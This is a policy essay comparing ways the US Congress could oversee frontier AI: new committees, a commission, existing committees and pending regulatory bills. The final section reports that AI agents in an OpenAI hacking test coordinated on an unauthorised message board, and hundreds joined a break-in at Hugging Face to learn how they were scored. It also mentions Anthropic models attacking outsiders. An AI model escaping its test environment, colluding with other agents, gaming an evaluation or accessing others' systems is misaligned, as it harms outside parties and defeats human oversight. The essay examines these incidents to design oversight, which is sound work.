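In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, proposes a joint select committee with a narrower purpose. The committee would focus on automated AI research and development, the use of AI systems to improve AI, which the think tank considers a danger urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Because the subject is narrow, existing committees would lose little jurisdiction, and the new committee would have a specific question to investigate. METR and Anthropic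 have already differed over whether Anthropic's July models crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Recent joint select committees have a poor record. In 2011 Congress gave a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans about three months to agree on cuts to the federal deficit. The law guaranteed the committee's bill a vote in both chambers without amendments, a greater advantage than the JCAE had, but the members could not agree on a bill. In 2018 Congress created two more committees, on pension plans and on its own budget process, and neither sent a bill to the floor. An AI panel might do better if members of both parties feared the same thing, but they would have to agree on a bill before a guaranteed vote could help.

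### A commission that includes outsiders

Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress who advised the commerce secretary under President Biden, wants Congress to start with a commission. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a body made up of the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and of companies, including AI developers. It would issue a first report after six months and answer four questions:

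- what the federal government should do about AI, and which abilities it needs to build
- what developers and the businesses that deploy AI must do, and how the government would enforce those duties
- how developers, agencies and allied governments should share information
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

Baird thought the government should immediately require independent reviewers inside companies and safety reviews of models, without waiting for the report. She cited two precedents, the Aspin–Brown Commission and the 9/11 Commission. The Aspin–Brown Commission, on which she served in the mid-1990s, advised Congress on what the intelligence agencies should do after the Cold War. The 9/11 Commission led to a reorganisation of those agencies. Baird also ran the Markle Foundation, a charity whose task force on national security published its advice early.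 She credits the task force with giving the 9/11 Commission a head start.

Her precedents also show what a commission does badly. The 9/11 Commission took about 20 months to report, far longer than six months. Congress then adopted much of the commission's advice about the executive branch but rejected its advice about congressional committees. An AI commission could therefore be useful for designing a regulator but much less useful for deciding which members of Congress should give up power.

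Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and enacted many of its recommendations in later defence bills. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies had relevant knowledge, but they also sold AI services to the government their executives were advising. Developers on Baird's commission would have a larger conflict of interest, because the commission would recommend the rules and penalties that applied to them.

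### The case for existing committees

Schumer has not adopted any of these plans. In November a spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda, so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. The incoming chairs will have staff, jurisdiction and subpoena power as soon as the Senate organises. A new committee would have to hire staff, find secure rooms and agree on rules while AI companies released new models.

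The Senate tried to coordinate the committees informally in 2023 and 2024. Schumer and three other senators formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which held forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. The group's plan, *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, said it aimed to complement the committees' usual work, because AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction. The group left the drafting of bills to the committees. Congress still has no general law on frontier AI safety.

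Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, blame part of that failure on secrecy. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that Schumer made a serious mistake by conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private. They had objected to his off-the-record meetings at the time, and they think the next leader should make AI policy in public.

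This criticism also applies to a new committee modelled on the JCAE or the intelligence committees, which do most of their work in closed session. An AI committee would need closed sessions to discuss unpublished safety tests and security weaknesses, but not to debate whether a developer should have a licence. It could also publish the testimony and the text of each bill. Other existing committees are more used to open hearings.

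The proposals differ in what they would do and in how Congress would create them.

| Proposal | Who would belong | Main task | What Congress would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee (Gallego, Luján, Hickenlooper) | Senators | Investigate and recommend legislation | A Senate resolution |
| Joint committee (Van Hollen, Slotkin) | Members of both chambers | Develop legislation and, in Slotkin's plan, oversee the industry | A concurrent resolution or a statute |
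| Joint select committee (Center for American Progress) | Members of both chambers | Act on automated AI research | A concurrent resolution or a statute |
| Commission (Baird) | Members of Congress, former officials, companies and experts | Recommend a system of regulation within six months | Probably a statute |
| Existing committees (Schumer) | Present members | Write bills and oversee AI within their own fields | Nothing new |

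### What Congress can do without the president

The House can create a committee by majority vote when it adopts its rules in January. The Senate can create one by resolution, but ending debate on a disputed resolution normally takes 60 votes. Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans unless the Senate agreed without a formal vote. Gallego's design has a practical advantage because Republicans are more likely to support a committee with shared leadership.

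The two chambers could create a joint committee by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. They did this in 1992 for a committee on reorganising Congress. They could also each adopt rules that refer bills to it, which would recreate much of the JCAE's power over legislation without a statute.

A joint committee might have less power than a Senate committee to enforce its subpoenas. The criminal contempt law covers witnesses who defy a joint committee, but President Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute them. The 1978 law that lets the Senate sue to enforce a subpoena mentions only the Senate and its own committees, so a joint committee might not be able to use it. Congress could solve this by having the joint committee's senators also sit as a Senate committee, or by amending the 1978 law.

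Companies would have no new duty to report to any of these committees. Congress can impose that duty only by statute, which would need Trump's signature or a veto override. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he remained opposed to regulation. Later that month he said leading technology firms had signed an accord to police themselves, and promised the government would not limit AI's development.

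Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 Democratic senators, supporters would need 11 Republicans. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, on the annual defence bill, in January 2021. He had objected partly because the bill did not repeal the law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over users' posts. An AI reporting duty would probably have its best chance as part of a similar bill, which many Republicans would want to pass anyway.

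Agreement will be difficult even without a veto. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

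Public opinion has moved faster than Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans thought the country should set safety guardrails for AI. The new bipartisan caucus in Congress, however, is an informal group of members and cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor.

Given these numbers, Democrats would do better to create a committee by resolution and seek the reporting duty in a separate bill. If they put both in one bill, a veto would leave them with neither. The committee could subpoena evidence for the reporting bill, and would still exist if a new president in 2029 were willing to sign that bill.

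### Overseeing the companies or overseeing a regulator

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compares the three main bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have put forward. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

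| Bill | Status | Distinctive power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat | Introduced in July and since revised | Evaluation of developers without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, by Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Not yet law | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and legal liability for harm that models cause to others |

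The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Its evaluators would resemble bank examiners more than today's embedded assessors do, because the companies would not choose them. Its liability rule could also help Congress, because a business that sued a developer over an AI agent's attack could demand internal documents in court, and some of them would become public.

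The July version of the FRONTIER Act details what a committee might learn from a regulator. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte, sponsored it. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. The organisation can see unredacted records and must report to the department and the developer at least every six months. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

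The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could face up to ten years in prison. No congressional committee has ever had comparable power over a company, and under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Chadha*, Congress could not give itself that power.

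Congress would learn much less than the regulator. The bill requires the secretary to send a copy of each emergency order within three days to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the two Judiciary committees, and to report to them on the use of these powers at least twice a year. But Congress as a whole would receive only a yearly summary of other incidents, which would omit company names and anything that might reveal trade secrets or weaken security. The first summary would be due in January 2028.

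A state attorney general, by contrast, could sign up to receive the incident reports themselves. The sponsors presumably wanted state prosecutors to help enforce the law, since the bill lets them sue developers for penalties. An official in Boston or Sacramento could therefore read a report that members of the Senate Commerce Committee could not.

The Senate would also have less control over Commerce than it had over the AEC. The regulator would be a new under secretary, and the July bill lets the commerce secretary choose that official without Senate confirmation. Senators therefore could not extract promises at a confirmation hearing, as the JCAE did from John McCone in 1958. The bill lets the department charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, so Congress would still control the rest of the regulator's budget.

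The bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, which might help employees reach the regulator, but it does not protect them if their employer finds out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the FRONTIER Act had no whistleblower protection, although Obernolte's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had strong protection. This lack of protection would also be a problem for a committee, which would depend on insiders to tell it when a company's official report had left something out.

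Hickenlooper's comparison with aeroplanes suggests why Congress may need access to both the regulator and the companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, and Congress oversees the FAA. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the House Transportation Committee gathered about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. It found that the FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, and that Boeing had withheld important information about the aircraft's flight-control software from the agency. The committee could not have found that information in FAA files alone.

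Relying on company records alone would also be a mistake. A committee with 40 staff could not test models or inspect several developers every day, and it would need a regulator to stop a dangerous model. But a regulator under an administration that opposes regulation could receive an alarming report and do nothing. Congress could guard against this by requiring developers to send serious incident reports to a committee and the Commerce Department at the same time.

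### The Hugging Face break-in under four designs

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how these differences would matter in practice. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

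The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement published by Representative Lori Trahan's office. The table treats each system as already in place when the break-in happened. The last row is based on the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

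| Design | Who must report | When Congress learns | Who can read the evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing committees | Nobody | When OpenAI discloses it | People OpenAI admits, and any committee that enforces a subpoena | Letters, hearings or a court case |
| Senate select committee | Nobody | When OpenAI discloses it | The same, but with one committee responsible for obtaining it | Hearings, a report and recommendations |
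| Statutory joint committee | OpenAI, to the committee | As events happen | The committee's members and permanent staff | Hearings and a bill sent to both chambers |
| Committee overseeing a regulator | OpenAI, to the Commerce Department | Within three days of an emergency order, or otherwise in a yearly summary | Commerce officials who need it, and state attorneys general who sign up | Assessments, fines or an order to stop |

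Under the existing committees, OpenAI decided when to announce the break-in and how much to say. Casar asked 23 questions, but members still did not get the logs. From January, a Democratic chairman could subpoena them, but several committees could claim jurisdiction and none would have to pursue the matter.

A Senate select committee would learn of the break-in at the same time as everyone else, but it would have technical staff ready and could order OpenAI to preserve its records that day. If Republicans agreed, it could subpoena the logs within a week or two. OpenAI might then negotiate over which staff could read them and where. If OpenAI refused to hand them over, the Senate could go to court, as it did with Backpage, and might wait a year for the documents. The committee could publish its findings and recommend a law, but it could not make OpenAI stop testing the agents.

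Members of the House would not automatically see what the Senate committee obtained. The House could create a similar committee, and the two would have to coordinate their requests.

**A statutory joint committee.** If Congress had adapted the 1946 clause to AI, large developers would have had to keep a joint committee "fully and currently informed" about safety tests, security and serious incidents. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in when it found out, whatever it told the public. It would probably also have had to report the activity in May and June. Members might then have asked before July how well its test environments were isolated.

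The law would need a penalty for failing to report, which the 1946 Act lacked. A committee cannot fine a company, so federal or state prosecutors would have to enforce the duty in court. The committee would also need to be free to warn people. If OpenAI shared the report only on condition that the committee keep it confidential, members would face the same condition that Clinton Anderson rejected over the Fermi reactor. Other companies that the agents might attack would need at least some of the information to protect themselves.

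**A committee overseeing a regulator.** Under the July bill, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department once it had reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" had happened. The bill's definition includes the loss of control of a model and, unlike California's law, does not require a death or injury, so the break-in would probably count.

But the bill does not define "loss of control". A company could argue that its agents escaped through a faulty test setup and that it never lost control of the model. Anthropic at first similarly attributed its own models' attacks on outsiders to a "misconfiguration". A rule that named unauthorised access to other people's computers would leave less room for dispute.

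After receiving the report, the under secretary could order a new outside assessment of OpenAI. If the company's verification organisation decided that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have to file another report within seven days. The secretary could suspend the agents only by finding that they posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. The break-in did not reach those thresholds, but the secretary could reasonably worry about what hundreds of cooperating agents might attack next.

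If the secretary issued an order, the four named committees would see the reasons within three days. If he did not, Congress might learn nothing from the department until its yearly summary, which would not name OpenAI. Members could still question the under secretary in a hearing or demand the incident report. The department might refuse to hand over the report, citing the bill's rule that only staff with a specific need to know may see such reports.

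The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would change different parts of this sequence. Approval before release would not have stopped the break-in, because OpenAI had not released the agents. Government evaluators working inside OpenAI could have noticed the unauthorised message board before the attack if they had been allowed to watch the test. But they would report to the Commerce Department, and Congress would learn of their findings only if the law required the department to pass them on.
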